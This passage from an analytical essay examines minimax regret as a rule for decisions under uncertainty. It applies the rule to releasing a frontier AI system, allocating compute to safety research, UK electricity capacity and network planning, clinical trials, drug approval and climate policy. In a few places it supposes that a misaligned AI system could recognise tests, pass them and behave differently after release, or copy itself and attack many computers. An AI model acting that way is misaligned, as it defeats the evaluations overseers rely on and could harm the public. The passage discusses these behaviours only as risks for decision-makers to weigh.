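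Narrowing the range can also lead to a worse choice, even if the new range is correct. If the true probability is 25%, release has an expected value of −25. A company that knew nothing about the probability would withhold and avoid that loss, but one that knew it was between 5% and 30% would release. *Robust Data-Driven Decisions Under Model Uncertainty* (2022) gives a similar example with a choice between a bet that pays 1 or nothing and a certain payment of two-thirds. Under minimax regret, someone who knows nothing about the odds takes the certain payment, but switches to the bet after learning that the chance of winning is at least 60%. If the chance is between 60% and two-thirds, the certain payment would have been better. This is a weak objection to the rule, since anyone who responds to evidence will sometimes do worse after learning something true.

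### What the company compares itself with

*Robust Data-Driven Decisions Under Model Uncertainty* measures regret differently, by calculating the regret in each state and then averaging it. Anderson and Zachary do the same when they limit the probabilities of scenarios. In the running example, the largest average regret is 120 for release (30% of 400) and 95 for withholding (95% of 100). The company therefore withholds under this measure, although the range of probabilities is the same.

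The figures of 50 and 75 come from comparing the company with one that knows the true probability of misalignment, as Dominitz and Manski do in their medical work. Comparing the company with one that knows whether the system is aligned gives 120 and 95.

In medicine, the true probability is the share of a group of patients who will fall ill. A finished AI system is already aligned or misaligned, so it is less clear what the true probability of misalignment would be. The company could mean the share of systems that would be misaligned if it repeated the training many times. If it has no such share in mind, averaging the regrets seems more faithful to Savage's definition.

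Anderson and Zachary show that minimax regret does not always amount to choosing some probability, although the midpoint result may suggest that it does. Their example has these regrets.

| Option | Scenario A | Scenario B | Scenario C | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Y | 0 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Z | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Minimax regret selects X, but no set of probabilities would make X the best choice on average. A coin toss between Y and Z has expected regrets of 2.5, 2.5 and 1, lower than X's in every scenario. A planner who measured regret after the toss could still prefer X, because the actual regret could be 5.

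### How rare complete ignorance is

Sunstein thinks regulators are rarely completely ignorant of probabilities. They can often say, for example, that a probability is above 1% but below 5%, even if they cannot choose a number in between. If he is right, a rule that treats every probability from 0% to 100% as possible will usually discard useful information.

Misalignment is plausibly an exception, because there is no track record and testing has limits. Sunstein asks whether the chance that AI will cause horrific harm within 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%, and doubts that anyone has a basis for answering.

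Published estimates of the danger from AI also differ widely. Gan cites, among others, survey medians of 5% to 10%, a forecasting group's estimate of 25% for a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and 75% for very rapid development with almost no safety effort. These are estimates of different things, so they do not give a range for any particular system. If a company did use 5% to 75% as its range, the midpoint would be 40%, and it would withhold the system in the running example.

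A company that can put even wide limits on the probability is no longer completely ignorant of it. In the running example, even if the probability could be as low as zero, the midpoint is below 20% if the company can rule out probabilities of 40% or more. If the release loss is 10,000, the company has to rule out anything above about 2%.

Much therefore depends on whether the company can defend an upper limit. It cannot derive one from good test results if the system may have recognised the tests, just as it could not use those results to put a limit on the chance that a misaligned system would pass. A company that rejects 40% only because it seems too high is relying on the kind of subjective judgment that minimax regret was meant to avoid.

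### Low regret and low risk

Gan applies minimax regret to how an AI lab divides its computing power, not to whether it releases a system. Gan assumes the hazards in the model rather than estimating them from data. The baseline's 75% chance of catastrophe, for instance, comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project.

A regulator must decide how to divide computing power among capability research, safety research and customers before knowing how well safety research works. The states are 13 possible safety technologies. They differ in how productive safety research is, whether its results carry over to stronger models, whether it benefits from growth in the lab's total computing power, whether it also speeds up capability research, and whether danger continues after the lab completes its most capable system.

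The options are fixed shares in steps of half a percentage point. Under all 13 technologies, each option must keep lost customer services to at most 11.5% and delay no capability milestone by more than 12 months. An option's regret is the extra chance of catastrophe compared with the best fixed shares a regulator could choose if they knew the technology.

The lab initially uses 50% of its computing power for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% to serve customers. Gan considers two cases, which differ in whether customers can use the computing power freed when capability research ends.

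| Can customers use the freed computing power? | Capability research | Safety research | Customers | Worst regret (points) | Worst regret if only customers give up computing power (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 50% | 14.5% | 35.5% | 5.90 | 5.90 |
| No | 41% | 14% | 45% | 4.86 | 8.92 |

If customers can use the computing power freed when capability research ends, they lose a lot from a delay, so the regulator takes the extra computing power for safety from their current share. Otherwise, they lose less from a delay, and the regulator takes the extra computing power from capability research.

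Here too, the result depends on a few states. The regret of 5.90 points occurs under a technology where safety research benefits from the lab's growing computing power and also speeds up capability research. Under the ten technologies where safety research does not speed up capability, the same shares have a regret of zero to two decimal places. Learning in advance whether safety research has this side effect would reduce the worst regret from 5.90 points to zero, while learning whether safety research is unusually unproductive would not change the worst regret. A regret calculation can therefore help a regulator decide what to investigate, although the answer depends on which technologies are listed.

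Gan warns that a rule with low regret can still leave a very high risk. Under one technology where danger continues after completion, the shares in the first row leave a 99.25% chance of catastrophe, but their regret is zero because no other permitted shares would do better. Under another technology, the chance of catastrophe is 98.06% and the regret is 0.24 points.

Measuring regret in percentage points also makes some large improvements look small. Reducing the chance of catastrophe from 99% to 98% doubles the chance of survival, but it counts the same as a reduction from 50% to 49%. Gan notes that using the underlying hazard instead could change how the options rank under the most dangerous technologies.

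Regret can rise when better options become available. If customers can use the freed computing power, raising the limit on lost services from 11.5% to 69.1% increases the worst regret from 5.90 to 7.78 points. The higher limit allows a regulator who knows the technology to do better, so the regulator who does not know it is compared with a better result.

A company deciding whether to release a system can also have low regret and high risk. In the earlier example where a rival brought only harm, the largest regret of release was 50, although the total loss could reach 400. The rival would cause the other 350 anyway. To prevent that loss, the company would need an option that the example did not include, such as helping the rival find the fault before release.

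## How the rule has been used in public policy

British officials use minimax regret, which they call "least worst regret", to decide each year how much electricity generating capacity to pay for. Anderson and Zachary also cite proposals to use it for siting facilities, managing waste and building flood defences. Economists have worked out what the rule would recommend in medicine and climate policy, but this work has been mainly academic.

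### Buying electricity capacity

Britain's capacity market pays power stations and other suppliers to be available in a future winter. The government holds one auction about four years ahead and a smaller one about a year ahead. The National Energy System Operator (NESO), which took over from National Grid in running the electricity system, recommends how much to buy. People may lose power if the government buys too little, while customers pay for capacity they don't need if it buys too much.

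Anderson and Zachary examine the calculation for the winter of 2019–20. The options were different amounts of capacity. The states were 19 scenarios, of which five were main forecasts of supply and demand and 14 were variations, such as a harsher winter or less renewable power. In each scenario, the cost was

£17,000 × energy that customers wanted but did not get (in megawatt-hours) + £49,000 × capacity (in megawatts).

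The first price is an estimate of what losing power costs customers, and the second is the cost of new capacity. An extra megawatt supplies one more megawatt-hour in every hour of shortage, so it is worth buying if shortages would otherwise last more than 49,000/17,000, or about 2.9, hours a year. This is close to the government's Reliability Standard, which allows an expected three hours of shortage a year.

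Anderson and Zachary note that the expected energy shortfall falls roughly exponentially as capacity rises. If capacity is u gigawatts above the best amount for a scenario, the regret in millions of pounds is then

(49/k) × (e^(−ku) − 1 + ku),

where k measures how quickly the shortfall falls, and u is negative if there is too little capacity. Suppose each extra gigawatt halves the shortfall, so k is about 0.69. Suppose also that the best capacity is 45 gigawatts in the most favourable scenario and 49 in the least favourable.

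| Capacity (GW) | Regret, most favourable scenario (£m) | Regret, least favourable scenario (£m) | Largest regret (£m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 0 | 864 | 864 |
| 47 | 45 | 114 | 114 |
| 47.4 | 62 | 62 | 62 |
| 49 | 130 | 0 | 130 |

The answer is above the midpoint, 47 gigawatts, because a shortage costs more than a surplus of the same size. An unneeded gigawatt costs at most £49 million, whereas each missing gigawatt doubles the energy shortfall. Adding scenarios whose best capacity is between 45 and 49 gigawatts would not change the answer. Similarly, only two of the 19 real scenarios determined the operator's figure of 47.8 gigawatts.

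Anderson and Zachary presented this finding to the operator, which studied its choice of scenarios more thoroughly in 2017 and found that its recommendation held up. Panel of Technical Experts (2017), a report by the independent advisers who check the calculation for the government, also discussed alternatives to the rule. In 2021 the panel was still concerned that the two scenarios that decide the result might be too extreme.

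Dent, Wilson and Zachary (2025) argue in *CSNP*, a note for NESO, that the method's apparent objectivity is "illusory". They point out that in the capacity calculation, the rule takes a weighted average of the best decisions for the most optimistic and most pessimistic scenarios. In the example above, the pessimistic scenario has a weight of 61%. Planners could choose the two scenarios to get a reasonable-looking answer, and the regret calculation would not reveal this.

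An earlier review by Dent, French and Zachary, which the energy regulator Ofgem commissioned in 2020, recommended building the analysis around a few core scenarios. NESO has also considered multiplying each scenario's regrets by a weight, much like a degree of membership. Dent and colleagues object that these weights are not probabilities, and that choosing them takes as much subjective judgment as choosing probabilities. In the capacity calculation, reducing an extreme scenario's weight may have no effect until the weight is low enough for the scenario to drop out.

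### The calculation in 2025 and 2026

The rule is still in official use. The panel's latest review, *Panel of Technical Experts Report on the NESO Electricity Capacity Report 2026* (DESNZ, 2026), covers the targets that NESO recommended to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero (DESNZ). These were 5.0 gigawatts for the one-year-ahead auction and 41.4 gigawatts for the winter of 2030–31. On 14 July 2026 the energy minister adopted both figures in *Security of Electricity Supply* (Shanks, 2026), but set aside 0.5 gigawatts of the larger one for a later auction.

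NESO reached the 5.0 gigawatts by adding a "risk premium" of 0.4 gigawatts to what minimax regret recommended. At £49,000 a megawatt, the premium would cost about £20 million. The Panel of Technical Experts (2025) described the first such premium, added a year earlier, as a departure from precedent.

NESO needed the premium because it now models more of the uncertainty with probabilities, which leaves fewer scenarios in the regret calculation. It set the premium to keep the reliability of electricity supplies close to the level ministers had previously chosen. This shows a weakness of the method, because a change in how planners describe uncertainty can change the recommendation even if the risk of a power cut stays the same.

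The panel supported the premium but asked for a more formal way to set it. It noted that ministers have chosen fewer expected hours of shortage than the standard of three, and that both prices in the calculation are more than ten years old. The prices also may not match the standard. The £17,000 figure was apparently an estimate of the cost of actual disconnections, but British law counts a shortage from when the operator starts emergency measures, which may be before anyone loses power.

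Despite these problems, three official reviews of the capacity market have described the government's decisions as cost-effective. That is some evidence that the rule can work as part of a larger process, though ministers also had expert advice and could change the targets. The panel expects NESO to move towards a fully probabilistic method, and in 2026 it recommended that NESO explain how.

### Choosing which power lines to build

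The system operator has also used minimax regret to decide each year which transmission projects to start and which to delay. If it built a line too early, customers would pay for something they hardly used. If it built one too late, it would have to pay some generators to produce less and others to produce more, because the network couldn't carry the power to where it was needed.

In September 2016 Ofgem asked the operator to reconsider its method because it was concerned that a single scenario, Gone Green, could lead minimax regret to recommend lines that would prove unnecessary. The reply, NESO's *Network Options Assessment Methodology Review*, accepted that the balance between the most and least demanding scenarios determined the result. The operator nevertheless kept the rule, arguing that people could abuse the main alternative by choosing probabilities that favoured the projects they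 wanted.

The operator added two safeguards. A committee would examine recommendations that were not clear-cut, with Ofgem invited to observe. The operator would also calculate how probable each scenario would have to be to justify an investment. That threshold is the break-even probability under another name, and calculating it would let an AI company's board question a verdict that depended on an implausible belief, even if nobody could give an exact probability.

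The operator also found that the yearly process tended to favour projects at the start, when spending was low, and less so later, when construction became expensive. The operator might therefore develop two competing lines at once. It saw this as an advantage, because good alternatives stayed available until more detailed studies could compare them.

NESO later commissioned a review of the method for its new long-term network plan. *CSNP* (Palmer, Lincoln and colleagues, 2025) recommended replacing minimax regret with robust Bayesian analysis. This method calculates the expected cost of each option under many sets of probabilities and looks for an option that is best, or nearly best, under most of them. Minimax regret came second among the four methods the reviewers scored.

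Palmer and colleagues compared the two methods using four scenarios and five possible network projects, which could be combined in 32 ways. Building all five was the minimax regret choice, with a largest regret of £1.5 million. It also had the lowest expected cost under 99.4% of the sets of probabilities they tried. When they raised the cost of this plan by £10 million (0.04%) in one scenario, the minimax regret choice changed to leaving out one of the projects.

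The reversal is not strong evidence against the rule, because the two plans were nearly equivalent and choosing the wrong one would have made little difference. The new plan's expected cost was never more than about £8 million above the best available, while the original cost was about £25 billion, as implied by a £10 million increase being 0.04%. The Bayesian method also switched plans, but it showed that the choice was close, since the new plan was best under only 57% of the sets of probabilities. Planners could also have seen this by comparing the plans' largest regrets instead of looking only at which plan the rule chose.

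The 57% depends on how the analysts sampled the probabilities and is not the chance that the plan is right. Sampling evenly across all possible combinations gives each of the four scenarios an average probability of 25%, much as the principle of insufficient reason would. Palmer and colleagues call these percentages "confidence", which could mislead readers who don't know how they were calculated.

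Dent and colleagues also prefer the Bayesian method, partly because they think the possible futures of the electricity network are understood well enough for planners to assign probabilities. That reason doesn't easily apply to a frontier AI system, though their objection that people can manipulate the options under minimax regret applies more readily.

NESO's project summary, *CSNP Decision Making Tool*, describes minimax regret as a method the operator has "historically used" to plan the network. Under the methodology for the new plan, NESO will judge each network design on its economics, its effects on the environment and communities, and whether it can be delivered and operated. The economic calculation will therefore be only part of the decision, whichever method NESO uses for it. Ofgem approved the methodology with conditions in *Approval of NESO's CSNP Methodology*.

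### Treating patients

In *Credible Social Planning Under Uncertainty*, Manski (2023) observes that medical guidelines often aim to "optimize patient care" without explaining what this means. If nobody knows which treatment is best, a doctor can't just choose the best one. Manski has applied minimax regret and related rules to medical treatment, clinical trials, vaccination, taxes and climate policy.

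Tuberculosis is one example. In 2010 the World Health Organization endorsed a new test, Xpert, which was faster and more accurate than examining sputum under a microscope. But later trials found that introducing it did not reduce illness or deaths, possibly because doctors were already treating many patients they suspected of having the disease, whatever the test showed. In 2019 Cassidy and Manski modelled a doctor's choice between testing first and treating without a test. They showed that when the doctor doesn't know how common tuberculosis is or how accurate the test is, dividing patients between the two approaches can be useful.

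For example, suppose that leaving a case untreated causes a loss of 100, treating a healthy person causes a loss of 10, and testing a patient causes a loss of 1. The test misses 15% of cases and wrongly identifies 2% of healthy people as ill. The doctor knows only that between 10% and 50% of her patients have tuberculosis.

| Policy | Average loss if 10% are ill | Average loss if 50% are ill | Largest regret |
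|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone without testing | 9.0 | 5.0 | 6.3 |
| Test everyone, treat those who test positive | 2.7 | 8.6 | 3.6 |
| Test 64%, treat the rest without testing | 5.0 | 7.3 | 2.3 |

Testing works better when the disease is rare, because it avoids many unnecessary treatments, but the cases it misses matter more when the disease is common. Testing about 64% of patients equalises the two regrets, just as releasing an AI system to 20% of customers did in the running example. The doctor can compare tested and untested patients and change the policy as she learns more.

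Researchers can also use regret to decide how large a clinical trial should be. In 2016 Manski and Tetenov proposed making trials large enough to keep the largest expected regret below a chosen limit. Suppose researchers give each of two treatments to 145 patients, and doctors then adopt whichever cured more of them. On average, this leads to at most about one fewer cure per 100 future patients than the better treatment would give, however effective the two treatments are.

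The largest regret occurs when the true cure rates differ by about 4.4 percentage points. Doctors would then choose the wrong treatment about 23% of the time, for an average loss of about 1 percentage point (23% of 4.4). They would rarely choose wrongly if the difference were larger, and a wrong choice would do little harm if it were smaller.

Researchers usually choose the size of a trial by its statistical power rather than by minimax regret. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 10 percentage points at the 5% significance level, they would need about 390 patients for each treatment. The two methods serve different purposes, and neither suits an AI system that may behave differently in tests than after release.

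### Approving a medicine

A regulator deciding whether to approve a medicine faces a choice much like the one over releasing an AI system, because she could approve a harmful product or refuse a useful one. The US Food and Drug Administration normally asks for clinical trials that show a statistically significant benefit, rather than comparing the largest regrets of approval and refusal.

In 2009 Manski proposed that the regulator allow limited sales of a new drug while long trials continued, instead of choosing between no sales and unlimited sales. The regulator would adjust the limit as evidence came in and make a longer-term decision when the trials ended. The proposal applies his argument for dividing a population between an old and a new policy. It resembles staged access to an AI system, but it was a proposed reform and does not describe how the regulator decides.

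How quickly the regulator could correct a mistake also matters. Suppose a vaccine would save 500 lives a month if it works and cause 800 deaths a month if it is harmful. A six-month trial would reveal which is true. If the regulator waits and the vaccine works, 3,000 people die whom it would have saved. If she approves it immediately and it is harmful, the number of deaths depends on how soon she notices the harm and withdraws the vaccine.

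| Time before withdrawal | Regret of approving a harmful vaccine | Regret of waiting if the vaccine works | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 800 | 3,000 | Approve now |
| 3 months | 2,400 | 3,000 | Approve now |
| 6 months | 4,800 | 3,000 | Wait |

The verdict changes at 3.75 months. A regulator with a good system for detecting side effects can therefore approve a vaccine on weaker evidence, even if she has no idea how likely it is to be harmful, because better monitoring makes early approval safer.

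An AI company could make a similar argument if it could quickly detect harm and withdraw its system. But an AI system may recognise that it is being tested, which a vaccine can't do, and a vaccine's side effects usually occur in patients whom doctors can examine and compare with other people. A week's delay in detecting harm, like OpenAI's in learning of the Hugging Face intrusion, may be short for a vaccine that harms a few hundred people but too long for a system that can copy itself or attack many computers at once.

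### Climate change

Climate policy is closer to AI in the size of the stakes and the difficulty of reversing a mistake. Cutting emissions too slowly could cause lasting damage, and cutting them too quickly could waste money that people need for other things. Scientists disagree about how strongly the climate will respond to emissions, and economists disagree about how much weight to give harm in the far future.

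An early study by Loulou and Kanudia (1999) applied minimax regret to cutting greenhouse gas emissions in Quebec. They showed how to use the rule with a large model of an energy system. In their experiments, only the extreme scenarios affected the answer, which Anderson and Zachary's theorem later helped explain.

Manski, Sanstad and DeCanio returned to the problem in 2021. They considered a planner who wants to minimize the combined cost of emissions cuts and climate damage. The options are emissions paths, and the states are climate models, any of which might be correct.

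In 2022 the same three economists added uncertainty about the discount rate, so each state combined a climate model with a discount rate. Their results favoured a fairly low rate of 2% a year. For most of the values they used to weigh costs against damage, the recommended policy kept temperatures less than 2°C above those of the first decade of the twentieth century.

A simpler calculation helps explain why minimax regret favours a low discount rate. Suppose a government can spend 100 today to prevent damage of 1,000 a century from now.

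| Discount rate | Value today of the damage | Regret of spending | Regret of not spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 370 | 0 | 270 |
| 2% | 138 | 0 | 38 |
| 4% | 20 | 80 | 0 |
| 7% | 1 | 99 | 0 |

If all four discount rates are possible, the government should spend the money, because the largest regret is 99 for spending and 270 for not spending. It would make the same choice if it were certain that the rate was below about 2.3%. Spending would not be worthwhile at 4%, the average of the highest and lowest rates. Low rates have more influence because they make damage in the distant future look much larger, whereas the government can't waste more than the 100 it spends, however high the rate is.

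The result therefore depends on the lowest rate the government considers. If it excluded 1%, the largest regret of not spending would fall to 38 and the government would not spend the money. Adding a rate of zero would raise that regret to 900. The same thing happened when the AI company added cancer cures or war to its list of states.

But a discount rate differs from most states of the world, because it is partly a moral judgment. Scientists may discover which climate model is most accurate, but no experiment will show how much we should care about people born in 2126. If a planner treats moral views as states, the view that makes the stakes largest will often determine the answer. People who hold other views may see this as unfair, particularly if they think they have good reasons to reject the one that prevails. Someone who used minimax regret to settle whether to count future generations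 in an AI decision would face the same objection.

These studies were academic analyses for a hypothetical planner. They show that a planner can apply minimax regret to a problem with disputed science and possibly irreversible damage. They provide less evidence about how well the rule works in practice, because nobody can compare the results of the recommended policy with the results the alternatives would have had.

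### How an AI release compares

The examples have some features that make minimax regret easier to use, though none of the three has all of them.

| | Electricity capacity | Approving a medicine | Climate policy | Releasing a frontier AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoffs | Official prices, though old ones | Illness and deaths, which doctors can count | Disputed estimates of damage | No agreed values for B or L |
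| Options | An amount of capacity | Approve, refuse or restrict | Paths for emissions | Often in dispute, and mostly proposed by the developer |
| Chances to learn | A new calculation every year | Trials, then monitoring of patients | Slow changes in the climate | A few systems, each different from the last |
| Correcting a mistake | A later auction can buy more | The regulator can withdraw the product | Some damage is permanent | Possible for some harms but not for others |

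The British government can calculate regret because it has chosen official prices for a power cut and for new capacity. People can at least describe how a power cut harms them, but they disagree widely about B and L for AI. A government could choose official values for both, which would make its assumptions easier to challenge, but it would have little experience to base those values on.

The electricity options are also fairly easy to define because they are different values of one target, such as 47 or 48 gigawatts, and do not require anyone to devise a new project. An AI release is more like network planning, where the companies that propose projects may influence the result by choosing which ones to list.

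The capacity auctions also let the government correct many of its mistakes. If it buys too little four years ahead, it can usually buy more later. In early 2026, DESNZ accepted NESO's advice to raise a one-year-ahead target by 0.5 gigawatts, to 6.3 gigawatts, partly because it expected some suppliers to drop out (DESNZ, 2026). Buying too much costs customers money, but the government can still make a better decision the following year.

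An AI company can also correct some mistakes by withdrawing or restricting a model, but it can't recover a copy that someone has already published. The electricity example therefore supports using minimax regret more strongly for a limited, closely monitored release than for an irreversible one.

These differences make the rule harder to apply to AI. Repeated decisions and good records make both payoffs and probabilities easier to estimate. NESO is moving towards a more probabilistic method partly because it can describe demand, weather and power station failures statistically. An AI company has a better reason to avoid probabilities, but it is also less able to estimate the gains and losses that minimax regret requires.

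The people making the calculation may also have different incentives in the two cases. The 2026 panel notes that a blackout would do some damage to NESO's reputation, but NESO would not pay for unnecessary capacity, so it might tend to recommend too much. An AI developer that bears little of the harm may instead lean towards release. For electricity, independent experts question the assumptions and publish their criticisms, and an elected minister makes the final decision. If an AI company calculated its regrets in private, outsiders would not have a similar chance to object.

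OpenAI relied on capability thresholds and tests, not regret, in its decisions about Astra. Thresholds avoid the need to assign a value to every benefit and harm, but someone still has to decide how much risk is acceptable and what users should give up to avoid it. Gan's work on dividing computing power uses minimax regret to model what a regulator could do, but it does not report an actual regulator's decision.
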